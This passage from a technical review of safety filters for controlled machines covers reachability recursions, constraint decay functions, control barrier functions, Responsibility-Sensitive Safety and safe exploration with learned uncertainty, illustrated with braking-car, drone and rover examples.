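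Stopping the computation early is dangerous because the accepted set starts too large and shrinks towards the largest feasible region. After one pass, it still contains four states from which the system cannot stay safe. Using a rule that checks too few steps ahead is the same mistake.

### The constraint decay function

The result of the recursion also depends on its starting values. If every value began at 100 instead of h(x), each pass would return 100 again, and all 52 states would look unsafe. This is a problem for methods that represent F with a neural network, because an untrained network gives arbitrary values.

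Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe functions that avoid this problem. One is the constraint decay function,

F(x) = γ^N(x),

where N(x) is the number of steps before the first violation and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. A state that already violates the constraint has the value 1. If no violation ever comes, N is infinite and the value is 0. With γ = 0.9, the car at distance 5 and speed 3 has the value 0.9³ = 0.729 under its safest policy.

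Let c(x) be 1 if the state violates the constraint and 0 otherwise. Under the safest policy, the function satisfies the Bellman equation

F(x) = c(x) + (1 − c(x)) γ · min over u of F(x′).

A Bellman equation defines the value of a state in terms of the values of the states that can follow it. In this one, a state that violates the constraint has the value 1, and any other state has γ times the value of its best successor.

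The iteration converges because of the factor γ. Suppose two starting guesses for F differ by at most δ at any state. After one pass, the results differ by at most γδ, because the guess enters the equation only through the term multiplied by γ, and taking the minimum over actions can't increase the difference. After k passes the difference is at most γᵏδ, so every starting guess leads to the same answer. If the first guess lies between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the error is below 0.01 after 44 passes.

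In practice, a learned value is rarely exactly 0, so a program has to treat some small value as safe. Hao and colleagues extend the function to do this, replacing the yes-or-no indicator c(x) with a number that grows with the size of the violation. In an emergency-braking test, the boundary they learned followed the true one over most of the state space.

The threshold matters because a distant violation has a small value too. With γ = 0.9 and a threshold of 0.01, a violation 44 or more steps away counts as safe. This is harmless for a car that can stop in 20 steps, but it would miss failures that develop slowly. Raising γ to 0.99 extends the limit to 459 steps, but bringing the error below 0.01 then takes up to 459 passes.

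### The cost of a grid

Both recursions visit every state in every pass, which is easy for 52 states. A grid with 41 points per dimension, or one point per metre over 40 m, has 41² = 1,681 states for a machine with two state variables. With six variables it has 4.75 billion states, and storing one four-byte number for each takes 19 gigabytes. With ten variables it has about 13 million billion states.

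Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025) report in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* that this kind of computation is usually limited to fewer than six state variables. A real machine also moves through states between the grid points, so the result is only approximate unless someone bounds the error.

The exact calculation can therefore be impossible in practice even when all the information is available. The alternatives below search for a large part of the region without visiting every state.

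### Planning into a hand-written region

A predictive filter can require its plans to end in a sound hand-written region. Every planned state has to satisfy the actual constraint, but only the last one has to lie in that region.

In the grid example, the destination can be the set of states that satisfy d ≥ 4v. The table shows the states from which the car can reach this set within a given number of steps without passing the obstacle.

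| Steps planned | v = 0 | v = 1 | v = 2 | v = 3 | States accepted | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 28 | 67% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 11 | 34 | 81% |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 39 | 93% |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 42 | 100% |

This region grows from inside, so stopping early costs only recall. Every state it accepts has a safe future, however short the plan.

*Maximal Controlled Invariant-MPC* (Dokania and Nakka, 2026) proves this for general dynamics. After the controller carries out the first action of a valid plan, the rest of the plan is still valid. Its last state lies in a control invariant region, so some further action keeps the machine there, and adding that action gives a new valid plan of the same length. The controller therefore never runs out of plans if it has one at the start. The plans end in the hand-written region, so the controller doesn't need to know the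 maximum one. The proof shows that every state along the way belongs to the maximum region.

They tested the method on a simulated vehicle that could accelerate and turn, near a round obstacle with a radius of 1 m. The hand-written barrier was

B(x) = 1 + v²/2 − distance to the obstacle's centre,

where v²/2 is the stopping distance at the maximum braking of 1 m/s². The barrier ignores the vehicle's heading, so a vehicle driving away from the obstacle needs as much room as one driving towards it. Dokania and Nakka checked 10,000 positions in a square with sides of 5 m, for two combinations of heading, speed and turn rate. Each planned step lasted 0.05 s.

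| Controller | Accepted, 1 m/s and straight | Accepted, 1.5 m/s and turning |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier applied throughout the plan | 72.4% | 44.4% |
| Barrier at the end only, 2 steps | 74.0% | 48.2% |
| Barrier at the end only, 6 steps | 79.8% | 61.0% |
| Barrier at the end only, 11 steps | 83.0% | 72.5% |
| Barrier at the end only, 21 steps | 84.2% | 79.7% |

The accepted share stayed the same for every plan length when the barrier was applied throughout. When it was applied only at the end, the number of rejected positions fell from 2,756 to 1,582 in the first case and from 5,560 to 2,034 in the second.

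These figures also give limits on the hand-written barrier's recall, which Dokania and Nakka do not calculate. The share of positions that are safe is at least the share the 21-step plans accept, and at most 87.4 per cent, because the obstacle covers about 12.6 per cent of the square. The same barrier formula therefore has a recall of between 83 and 86 per cent for the straight-moving vehicle and between 51 and 56 per cent for the faster, turning one.

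The extra states were useful in another test, where the vehicle had to circle the obstacle at 0.69 m/s, only 10 cm from its edge. The barrier requires 24 cm at that speed, so the whole path lay outside the barrier's region. The controller that applied the barrier throughout either kept too far away or moved too slowly. The new controller followed the path, but it needed plans of 30 to 40 steps.

But the controller has to solve an optimisation problem at every step, which can be slow for nonlinear dynamics. Dokania and Nakka save time by starting each search from the previous plan with one braking action added, the same construction they use in their proof.

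### Large invariant sets for linear machines

If the next state is a linear function of the state and action, and the constraints are convex, other methods can find large control invariant sets without a grid. Wabersich and colleagues did this for a chain of five inverted pendulums with ten state variables. They represented the set as a zonotope, a symmetric shape with flat faces that a computer can store as a short list of line segments. Finding a zonotope inside the largest set that tolerates a chosen disturbance took about one second. A classical method for computing the largest set without disturbances had not finished after 24 hours.

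The zonotope took far less time to compute, but its recall, the share of the largest set that it covered, was not measured. Measuring it would have required the calculation that failed to finish.

Their main contribution is a way to turn any such set into a barrier. For a convex control invariant set Ω with the origin inside it, let g(x) be the factor by which Ω has to grow or shrink for x to lie on its edge. The barrier is

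B(x) = g(x) − 1.

For example, if Ω is the interval from −2 to 2, the state x = 1 lies on the edge of a copy of Ω half the size, so g = 0.5 and B = −0.5. The region B ≤ 0 is exactly Ω, so the conversion loses no states. The designer can still limit how fast the machine approaches the edge, as with any other barrier.

In the pendulum test, Wabersich and colleagues shrank the set to 0.9 of its size in every direction. This guarantees that the filter can bring the pendulums back if they start in the outer layer. But a margin that is small along each axis can remove most of the region when a machine has many state variables. In ten dimensions, a set scaled by 0.9 keeps only 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent, of its volume.

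For a small system, a designer can compute the entire safety filter in advance. Wabersich and colleagues computed the largest invariant set for a real electric motor with two state variables and stored the filter as a table of 127 cases. The filter took at most 28 microseconds per decision, well within the 150 available. But the method works only for linear models, so it doesn't apply directly to a vehicle that steers around an obstacle.

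### Learning the region with a neural network

A neural network can represent a value function or barrier for a machine with too many states for a grid. One approach is to correct a barrier that somebody has already written. Dai, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2022), in *Learning a Better Control Barrier Function*, start from a cautious barrier B₀ and train a network to supply the missing part:

B(x) = B₀(x) + ΔB(x).

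For the rule d ≥ 4v, the ideal correction would reduce the required distance by 3, 5 and 6 units at speeds 1, 2 and 3.

The training program penalises the network if B is too high at a safe state or too low at an unsafe one. It also penalises safe examples in which the recorded action breaks the rate condition. When unsafe examples are scarce, it also penalises large corrections to keep the network from labelling every state safe. Dai and colleagues usually give errors at unsafe states more weight, because accepting an unsafe state is worse than rejecting a safe one.

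The unsafe examples come from simulating the known model, so the real system never has to enter those states. Every few steps, the program simulates where the current barrier would lead. If the simulation ends in a violation, the program saves the simulated states as unsafe examples, and a model predictive controller takes over.

Dai and colleagues first tested their method on a moving mass that had to reach a target without exceeding a speed of 3. The hand-written barrier limited the speed to 2, which a person could fix by changing one number. The task therefore tests whether training can recover a known boundary, and is weak evidence that it can find one that nobody could write. The other test was a ball balancing on a beam. They conclude from the simulations that their learned barriers are less conservative.

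Feasible policy iteration, the method that Yang and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from a policy instead of a barrier. It repeats three steps:

1. Calculate the return of the present policy from each state.
2. Calculate the policy's constraint decay function, which shows the states from which the policy stays safe.
3. Improve the policy. Inside that region, choose the action with the best return among those that stay in the region. Outside it, choose the action that leads to the lowest constraint decay value.

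Suppose the first policy for the car on the grid never brakes. It is safe only in the 13 states where the car is parked. Outside that region, the improved policy brakes wherever this delays the crash, and its region has 41 states. It still misses the state at distance 6 and speed 3. If the car never brakes again after the current step, it crashes two steps later whether it brakes or coasts now, so the policy keeps coasting there. At the next improvement, the policy switches to braking in that state because this leads into the new region. This completes the largest feasible region, which has 42 states.

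The region can't shrink. Each new action is at least as safe as the old one if the old policy takes over afterwards. Using the new actions at later steps too can't raise the constraint decay values, so a state with the value 0 keeps it.

Yang and colleagues add that the best performance requires the maximum feasible region. This is true for their objective, which is to get the best return from every state in that region, not just from a task's starting states.

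The proofs assume a finite number of states and exact values for all of them, so they don't remove the computation a grid requires. A neural network lets the method handle larger problems, but errors in the network can break the guarantee. Yang and colleagues had no violations in their experiments on low-dimensional tasks, but on high-dimensional tasks they claim only fewer violations than earlier methods.

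### Restoring the guarantee

A network can fit all its training examples and still accept an unsafe state between them. One remedy is to find an upper bound ε on the error. If the learned reachability value is within ε of the true value everywhere, every state with a learned value of −ε or less has a safe future. Suppose the learned values for the grid are correct, but the designer can prove only that they are within 1 unit of the true values. Accepting only states with values of −1 or less then excludes 4 of the region's 42 states, or about 10 per cent.

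To find ε, Wabersich and colleagues propose networks whose output can't change faster than a known rate, together with checks on a finite grid of states. The rate limits how large the error can get between grid points. But the number of checks grows with the number of state variables in the same way as in the original calculation. For a vehicle-steering task with six state variables, they trained a network on a million samples, equivalent to only ten points per variable. Even with a proven ε, their learned filter guarantees only that the machine ends up close to the safe set, not that it always stays inside.

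Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, avoid having to verify the network. Their method needs a small base set that a simple controller can provably hold, such as the states close to driving straight at a steady speed. A learned backup policy steers the machine into this base set from outside. At each decision, the filter simulates the backup policy from the present state for a time T. In the sign convention used here, the barrier is

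B(x) = max{ the largest h(x_t) for t from 0 to T, B_base(x_T) },

where x_t is the simulated state after time t. The region B ≤ 0 therefore contains exactly the states from which the backup policy reaches the base set in time without a violation. A poorly trained policy makes this region smaller but can't make it unsafe, because the simulation checks the result directly.

Yun and colleagues train the backup policy with a mirror image of the constraint decay function. A state's value is βᴺ, with β between 0 and 1, if the policy safely reaches the base set from that state in N steps, and 0 if it never does. The value is higher when the policy gets back sooner, so training favours policies that can get back within T from many states.

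The filter restricts each action so that a safe route back remains available, and the task policy then trains with the filter in place. Yun and colleagues compared learned backup policies with hand-designed ones on two simulated tasks whose target paths deliberately left the permitted area. In one, a vehicle had to stay within 1.8 m of the centre of its lane while following a path that swung out to 2.5 m. In the other, a drone with ten state variables had to fly a vertical loop under a ceiling lower than the top of the loop.

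| Task and backup policy | States with a safe return | Position error |
|---|---|---|
| Lane, hand-designed | 0.23 | 0.97 m |
| Lane, learned | 0.33 | 0.53 m |
| Drone, hand-designed | 60% | 1.34 m |
| Drone, learned | 84% | 0.59 m |

The lane figures are the researchers' measure of the set's size, and the drone figures cover only states relevant to the task. All four controllers were safe in all 10,000 runs. Near the ceiling, the share of states with a safe return nearly doubled, from 35.5 to 69.3 per cent. Some of the remaining error is unavoidable, because a vehicle that followed the lane path perfectly but stopped at the 1.8 m limit would still have an error of about 0.35 m. The vehicle with the learned policy held its intended speed less well, a goal its reward weighted less.

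A conventional barrier was just as safe but much less accurate on both tasks, with a position error of 1.75 m for the vehicle and 3.71 m for the drone. The simulated backup could use both thrust and tilt to control the drone, but the barrier could use only thrust because tilting affects height less directly.

With a longer simulation time, the learned region for the vehicle covered 98.18 per cent of the maximum feasible region, which Yun and colleagues approximated with a reachability calculation on a grid. This is direct evidence that a learned policy can recover almost the whole region, but only for a vehicle with three state variables at one speed, 5 m/s. A comparable grid for the drone would be far too large, so it is unknown how much of the drone's maximum feasible region the learned region covers.

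The method is practical for machines of this size. Training the drone's backup policy took 40 minutes and its task policy nearly 13 hours, and each decision then took 0.62 milliseconds. The computation needed for the simulation grows with the cube of the number of state variables rather than exponentially.

The guarantee holds only if the machine starts inside the region, the filter acts often enough that nothing goes wrong between its checks, and, most importantly, the simulation matches the machine. A car on the grid at distance 6 and speed 3 can stop exactly at the obstacle, but it will crash if its brakes fail to respond for a single step. When the model is uncertain, the recursion has to allow for the worst possible next state as well as the best action.

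## Uncertain dynamics: how safety margins shrink the zone and which data widen it

The calculations in the previous section need an accurate dynamics model, which engineers rarely have. Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, in *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, count deriving, fitting and checking such models among the most time-consuming parts of designing a safety-critical controller. A designer with only a rough model can still build a safe filter by allowing for every way the machine might behave, but this safety margin shrinks the zone. Measurements can restore some of the lost zone if they rule out behaviour that the margin protects against.

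### Models that give a set of next states

An uncertain model f̂ gives a set f̂(x, u) of possible next states for each state x and action u. The model is well-calibrated if this set always contains the true next state:

f(x, u) ∈ f̂(x, u) for every x and u.

For example, if a model's predicted position is never wrong by more than 0.5 m, the set of all positions within 0.5 m of the prediction is well-calibrated.

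A feasible zone Z under f̂ must meet the same two conditions as before, except that for every pair (x, u) in Z, all the states in f̂(x, u) must appear in Z. If f̂ is well-calibrated, f̂(x, u) contains the true next state, so the machine can always stay in Z.

Making a model more precise never shrinks its maximum feasible zone. To see this, suppose f̂₁(x, u) ⊆ f̂₂(x, u) for every pair, and take any feasible zone Z under f̂₂. Its states satisfy the constraint, and every next state that f̂₂ allows appears in Z. The next states that f̂₁ allows are among these, so Z is also a feasible zone under f̂₁. Since the maximum feasible zone Z* is the union of all feasible zones,

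Z*(f̂₂) ⊆ Z*(f̂₁).

The true dynamics are the most precise well-calibrated model, so the maximum zone under any other well-calibrated model lies inside the maximum zone under the true dynamics. Uncertainty can therefore lower recall, but it can't add an unsafe pair to the zone as long as the model is well-calibrated.

Yang and colleagues base these definitions on sets instead of probabilities because a strict guarantee has to cover improbable next states too. This works only if the errors have a known limit. If errors of any size were possible, even with very low probability, the set of possible next states would contain every state and no action would count as safe.

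The size of the zone also depends on how the designer describes the uncertainty. On the grid from the previous section, with distances from 0 to 12 and speeds from 0 to 3, the car had 42 safe states. Suppose its brakes may fail to respond for one step. In the simplest uncertain model, every braking action can lead to a speed of either v − 1 or v. This model is well-calibrated, but it allows the brakes to fail at every step, so only the 13 parked states remain safe.

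A better model has an extra state variable that records whether the failure has happened. The failure is worst at the first step, when the car is fastest, because it then adds v units to the stopping distance. The car needs 2, 5 and 9 units at speeds 1, 2 and 3, instead of 1, 3 and 6. This leaves 36 of the 42 states safe before the failure happens. Both models are well-calibrated, but this one keeps 86 per cent of the states, while the other keeps 31 per cent.

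### Which brake measurements help

Suppose the designer of the braking car knows only that full braking gives a deceleration between 6 and 10 m/s². The filter has to use the lowest value, 6, so it requires d ≥ v²/12, or 33.3 m at 20 m/s. If tests show that the deceleration is always at least 9, the requirement becomes d ≥ v²/18, or 22.2 m. If the brakes actually deliver 10, the higher bound raises the recall from 87 to 98 per cent over the usual range of distances and speeds.

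Some measurements make the model more precise without enlarging the zone. If tests show that the brakes never deliver more than 9 m/s², the range narrows from 6–10 to 6–9 m/s², but the car still needs 33.3 m to stop because that distance is calculated from the lower end of the range. Useful tests therefore measure the weakest braking the car will ever have, for example with worn pads, a full load and a wet road. An average of 9.5 m/s² on a dry track would not justify assuming a minimum of 9 m/s².

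Test results also have errors. Suppose the tests give an estimate of 9.5 m/s² for the weakest braking, with a standard deviation (a measure of the likely error) of 0.25 m/s². A cautious designer subtracts several standard deviations from the estimate.

| Standard deviations subtracted | Braking assumed | Distance required at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.0 m/s² | 22.2 m |
| 4 | 8.5 m/s² | 23.5 m |
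| 10 | 7.0 m/s² | 28.6 m |
| 14 | 6.0 m/s² | 33.3 m |

A designer who subtracts 14 standard deviations gains nothing from the tests, because the original range already guaranteed 6 m/s².

A narrower range also does more harm if it is wrong. If ice reduces the braking to 5 m/s², a car braking from 20 m/s hits the obstacle at 8.2 m/s when it starts to brake 33.3 m away, and at 13.3 m/s when it starts 22.2 m away.

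### A worst case about other drivers

In traffic, the next state also depends on what other drivers do, and brake tests on one's own car can't reduce that uncertainty. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, address it with hand-written rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a formal verification study of RSS, describes how the rules work much like a safety filter. At a safe distance, a car may accelerate or brake freely within its limits. At a shorter distance, it must make a fixed response within a set reaction time.

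For one car following another, the rule assumes that the leader suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The follower keeps accelerating during its response time ρ and then brakes gently. With v_r for the follower's speed and v_f for the leader's, the minimum safe gap is

d_min = max{ 0, v_r ρ + ½ a_acc ρ² + (v_r + ρ a_acc)² / (2 a_own) − v_f² / (2 a_lead) },

where a_acc is the follower's greatest acceleration, a_own is the least braking it will apply and a_lead is the hardest braking the rule expects from the leader.

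Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, with ρ = 1 s, a_acc = 2, a_own = 4 and a_lead = 8 m/s². The follower covers 21 m during its response time and reaches 22 m/s. It then needs 60.5 m to stop, while the leader stops in 25 m. The gap therefore has to be 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 m. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | Gap required | Evidence that would justify the change |
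|---|---|---|
| Response time of 0.5 s | 40.4 m | The longest delay between the leader's braking and the follower's, measured through the sensors, software and brakes |
| No acceleration during the response | 45.0 m | Tests showing that the controller never accelerates at short gaps |
| Own braking of at least 6 m/s² | 36.3 m | Brake tests in the worst conditions in which the car will drive |
| Leader's braking of at most 6 m/s² | 48.2 m | Data on other vehicles, or a legal limit on how hard they brake |

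The designer can't choose these values freely, because the proof assumes that a_own is smaller than a_lead. With a_own = 8 and a_lead = 4, the formula gives a gap of 1.25 m, but the follower would hit the leader while both were still moving unless the gap was at least 7.5 m. Entering excellent brake-test results for the follower could therefore make the formula unsafe.

The assumption about the leader is the hardest to support with measurements. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that the follower can't know exactly how hard the car ahead can brake. If the leader brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the required gap rises from 56.5 m to 61.5 m, and a follower that kept the shorter gap could hit it at 6.3 m/s. A rule with no limit on the leader's braking would treat the leader as already stopped and require 81.5 m, which they consider incompatible with normal traffic flow. They want regulators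 to set the values and suggest they could differ between human and robotic drivers and between dry, wet and icy roads.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) assumes that other drivers behave reasonably, so its model deliberately leaves out some of what they could physically do. On a motorway with several lanes, a car can have others on every side, and no action will save it if they all steer into it. A filter that had to avoid every such situation would leave the car "staying in the parking lot", in the words of the RSS paper. RSS guarantees that a car following its rules will not cause a collision, which is weaker than guaranteeing that the car will never be in one.

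### A margin that varies with location

Designers often apply one worst-case margin everywhere, even though the uncertainty varies. Suppose a robot 0.5 m wide has to pass through a 1 m gap, and its position estimate may be wrong by up to 0.3 m. If the filter widens the obstacle on each side by 0.3 m, only 0.4 m remains and the robot can't pass. If the robot's sensors keep the error near the gap to at most 0.1 m, the filter can use a 0.1 m margin there, which leaves 0.8 m, enough for the robot to pass.

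van Dolderen (2025), in *Confidence-Adaptive Lipschitz-Managed Control Barrier Functions for Risk-Aware Control*, a master's thesis, builds a filter that uses such local error limits. A standard filter for uncertain positions tightens the barrier's rate condition by

(L₁ + L₂‖u‖) ε,

where ε is the greatest possible error in the estimated state. L₁ and L₂ limit how fast the terms of the condition can change from one state to the next. Instead of taking the worst values over the whole workspace, van Dolderen uses the value of ε for the present location and the values of L₁ and L₂ for the area the robot can reach in the next two steps.

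If the robot still can't make progress, a supervisor discards the largest sampled values of L₁ and L₂ while lowering the speed limit. In simulations of a gap and a cluttered room, this reduced conservatism by up to 68.5 per cent compared with the standard filter, and the robot didn't collide.

The worst-case guarantee applies only when the filter discards no values and the true error stays within the local limit ε. It also requires the sampled values to include the steepest change in each part of the workspace, which sampling alone can't ensure. If sensor readings near the gap were wrong but had low estimated uncertainty, the robot would get closer to the obstacle than it would with the uniform margin.

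### Learning the uncertainty from data

A machine can also learn its error limits from measurements made while it operates. Much of the early work used Gaussian processes, which use noisy measurements of an unknown function to give an estimate μ and a standard deviation σ for every input. The standard deviation is small near the measurements and grows with distance from them. How quickly it grows depends on the kernel, a formula the designer chooses to describe how closely the function's values at neighbouring inputs are related.

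Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, applied this to a simulated Mars rover. The rover knew how its actions would move it but not the height of the ground, so the uncertainty was in the constraint function h instead of the dynamics f. Their algorithm starts from a small set of known safe states and repeats four steps:

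1. It marks the states that are safe even at the pessimistic end of their confidence intervals, which extend a chosen number of standard deviations either side of μ.
2. It keeps only those that the rover can reach safely and from which it can return.
3. Among these, it looks for states where a measurement could show that further states are safe, and sends the rover to the most uncertain one.
4. The rover takes a measurement there, and the algorithm updates the Gaussian process.

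The test area measured 120 by 70 m and included a hill too steep to climb and a crater the rover could enter but not leave. In 525 rounds, the rover explored over 80 per cent of the area it could reach safely. Without the second step, it soon got stuck in a state with no safe route onwards. When it always went to the most uncertain safe place instead of using the search in the third step, it stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area. Choosing measurements that could enlarge the safe set was therefore much more effective than reducing uncertainty in general.

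Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the rover never violates the constraint and eventually finds the whole safely reachable set to within a chosen accuracy. For this proof, the confidence intervals have to extend √β standard deviations either side of the estimate, with

β = 2B + 300 γ log³(t/δ).

Here t is the number of measurements, B limits how irregular the unknown function can be, and γ measures how much information t measurements can provide. Even with B = 0 and γ = 1, 100 measurements and δ = 0.05 give √β ≈ 363. In the brake-test example, 14 standard deviations were already enough to make the measurements useless.

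In the experiment, the researchers set β = 2 instead, which by their formula gives intervals of about 1.4 standard deviations either side. A normally distributed error falls outside such an interval about 16 per cent of the time. They also treated slopes above 25 degrees as unsafe, although the rover could climb 30, and had to tune the kernel to get both safety and good exploration. The rover's safe run is evidence for these settings, but the theorem does not cover them. A rover on unmapped ground would need a suitable kernel before it started.

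*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) uses Gaussian processes to learn the dynamics themselves. The designer supplies an approximate model, and the Gaussian process estimates its errors. The paper's definition of a well-calibrated model is looser than the one above, because the intervals only have to contain the true dynamics with probability at least 1 − δ.

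They define safety through a Lyapunov function V(x), which is zero at a target state and positive everywhere else. If V falls at every step from every state with V(x) ≤ c, the machine can't leave this region and eventually reaches the target. Since the next state is uncertain, the algorithm uses the upper limit

V(μ) + L β σ < V(x),

where μ is the predicted next state and L limits how fast V can change. (The full condition has another small term for gaps between the grid points the algorithm checks.) Suppose V is 5 now and 4 at the predicted next state. If Lβσ is 1.5, the upper limit is 5.5 and the algorithm rejects the action. If further measurements reduce Lβσ to 0.5, the upper limit is 4.5 and the algorithm accepts the same action.

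An earlier paper, *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (2016), had used such experiments to learn how large this region is. Berkenkamp and colleagues also improved the policy during the experiments. They tested the method on a simulated inverted pendulum, starting from a model with too small a mass and no friction. After 50 measurements, the estimated region had grown but still lay inside the true one, and the pendulum had never fallen.

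They too replaced their theoretical intervals, which were too conservative, with narrower ones of two standard deviations. The narrower intervals give a high probability of safety at each state separately instead of at all states together. Requiring the machine to approach a target also makes the region smaller than necessary for some tasks. For example, a drone can circle safely forever without settling at a target.

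*Learning-based Parameterized Barrier Function for Safety-Critical Control of Unknown Systems* (2024) replaces the probabilistic limit on a Gaussian process's error with a deterministic one. The true error never exceeds this limit under the paper's assumptions, one of which is that the chosen kernel can represent the unknown part of the dynamics. The deterministic limit is more conservative than the probabilistic one, but it shrinks as data accumulate. More data also slow the filter down. With ten times as many measurements, it takes about ten times as long to compute each estimate and a hundred times as long to compute its uncertainty.

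### When the true behaviour lies outside the limit

All these guarantees fail if the true dynamics lie outside the model's set of possible next states. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) describes how wide error limits shrink the safe set and restrict learning, while limits that are too narrow make the guarantee worthless.

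They combine a Gaussian process with reachability analysis. In discrete time, the recursion from the previous section becomes

F(x) = max{ h(x), min over u of max over x′ in f̂(x, u) of F(x′) }.

The filter chooses the best action, assuming that each action leads to the worst next state the model allows. As the Gaussian process learns more about the disturbances at each state, f̂(x, u) shrinks and the region F ≤ 0 can grow.

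Their main addition is to check the error limits while the machine is running. If the observed disturbances no longer fit the limits, the filter takes over even if the model still classifies the state as safe. They also prove that a limit which is correct now stays correct for a time of at least

Δt = m / ((L_d + L_D) C).

Here m is the distance between the true disturbance and its limit, L_d and L_D are the greatest rates at which the disturbance and the limit can vary from state to state, and C is the greatest speed at which the state can change. With m = 0.5, L_d + L_D = 1 and C = 2, the limit stays correct for at least 0.25 s. This gives the filter time to react, but only if disturbances vary gradually, so the proof doesn't cover a car that drives from dry asphalt straight onto ice.

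Fisac and colleagues tested their method on a real quadrotor that was learning to fly up and down near the ground. It learned a suitable policy without crashing, although the safety calculation treated it as a point mass. They then switched on a fan, which produced a disturbance the quadrotor had never encountered. It moved away from the disturbed air when the online check was running, but without the check it could hit the ground even under a safety policy designed to tolerate disturbances.

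The check has to detect the problem early enough. Suppose the braking car's filter assumes 9 m/s², but the brakes deliver only 7. If the check detects this when the car is 22.2 m from the obstacle and moving at 20 m/s, the car will still crash, at 9.4 m/s. The car can stop only if the check detects the weaker braking at least 28.6 m away. A brief brake test at a longer distance would be enough, but a filter that doesn't override the policy until the last moment would never run one.

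### Zones learned from recorded data

Recovery RL (Thananjeyan and colleagues, 2021) does not explicitly model the uncertainty. According to Yang and colleagues, it trains a neural network on previously recorded data to approximate a feasible zone. The network's output determines whether the task policy or a separate recovery policy controls the machine. This boundary is more flexible than a hand-written constraint, but Yang and colleagues warn that the result depends heavily on how well the data cover the possible states and actions. Data with good coverage are often scarce for dangerous machines. For example, if a car's records include no braking harder than 5 m/s², they provide no direct evidence about what happens at 9 m/s².

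Schoellig and colleagues compare learning methods by what prior knowledge they require and how they limit their errors. Several of their examples are relevant to the size of a safe zone.

| Method | What the designer supplies | How it limits the error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | A linear structure or a list of functions to combine | Ranges for the coefficients |
| Bayesian linear regression | A list of functions, an initial estimate of their coefficients and a noise model | Probabilistic limits, which are overconfident if the functions are unsuitable |
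| Gaussian process | An initial estimate of the function, a kernel and a noise model | Probabilistic limits |
| Neural network model | A network design and, optionally, limits on how fast the dynamics vary | Limits derived from that rate, or approximate probabilities |
| Reinforcement learning without a model | A reward and a definition of the states and actions | None |

None of these methods gets a reliable error limit from data alone. A list of functions or a kernel is also a human-designed assumption, and an unsuitable one can make the zone too small or unsafe, just as an unsuitable barrier can. With a list or kernel, though, data can then reduce the remaining uncertainty.

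When the dynamics are known, a designer can enlarge the zone without such data. Rabiee and Safari (2023), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, start with several cautious backup policies and train a neural network as another. As in Yun and colleagues' method, the filter relies on simulating the way back to a small base set, so training recovers only the part of the zone lost to poor backup policies.

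Researchers disagree about how much of the remaining loss can be recovered with data. Yang and colleagues argue that it is unclear whether earlier exploration methods can reach the maximum feasible zone. Turchetta and colleagues prove that their algorithm finds everything it can safely reach, but they assume known dynamics. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove a similar result for unknown dynamics, but only for regions defined by a given Lyapunov function, and the practical version they tested lacks this exploration guarantee. Neither proof covers a machine that has to learn its dynamics while obeying a general constraint, which Yang and colleagues' equilibrium method addresses.

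## Widening the zone using only data gathered inside it

In safe equilibrium exploration (SEE), a method from Yang and colleagues, the machine begins in a small zone that is safe under a rough model of its dynamics. It tries every action in that zone, and a program uses the results to rule out some of the next states that the model allows outside the zone. The more precise model often permits a larger zone, where the machine can try more actions. The process ends when both the zone and the model stop changing.

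The method assumes deterministic dynamics, meaning that an action in a given state always leads to the same next state. One exact measurement therefore shows the action's effect in that state.

### When a zone can grow

Let Z be a feasible zone under an uncertain model f̂. Yang and colleagues prove that Z can grow exactly when there is a non-empty set ΔZ of state-action pairs outside Z with two properties:

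- every state in ΔZ satisfies the constraint;
- every next state that f̂ allows for a pair in ΔZ appears in Z or in ΔZ.

If such a set ΔZ exists, adding it to Z gives a larger feasible zone. Conversely, if a larger feasible zone exists, the state-action pairs in the maximum feasible zone but not in Z form such a set. The pairs in ΔZ can depend on each other. For example, if a machine can only move back and forth between two states outside Z, neither move qualifies alone, but both qualify together. ΔZ can also contain an untried action in a state that Z already includes.

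Suppose Z is the maximum feasible zone under the model f̂₁, and further measurements give a new model f̂₂. As a corollary, Z can grow under f̂₂ only if f̂₂ rules out a next state that f̂₁ allowed for some pair outside Z. Otherwise ΔZ would have had both properties under f̂₁ too, so Z would not have been the maximum.

The machine can only take measurements inside Z, and even perfect knowledge of every action there can't enlarge the zone unless some assumption connects those results to what happens outside. For the brake tests in the previous section, the designer assumed that one number described the weakest braking at all speeds. If braking at 20 m/s could be unrelated to braking at 10 m/s, tests at low speed would provide no information about a faster car.

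Yang and colleagues conclude that safe exploration needs a continuity assumption. Strictly, the corollary requires only some link between inside and outside, and a formula with one unknown constant would also provide it. They choose Lipschitz continuity, which requires no formula. It limits how much the next state can differ between two state-action pairs:

d(f(x₁, u₁), f(x₂, u₂)) ≤ L · d((x₁, u₁), (x₂, u₂)),

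where d is the distance between two states or two pairs, and L is a constant.

### How one measurement rules out next states

Suppose the next states are whole numbers and the machine has measured one transition, which leads to 0. A neighbouring pair at distance 1 has five possible next states, from −2 to 2. With L = 1.9, its next state must be within 1.9 of 0, so the program can remove −2 and 2. With L = 2.0, −2 and 2 are still allowed, so the program can't remove any of the five.

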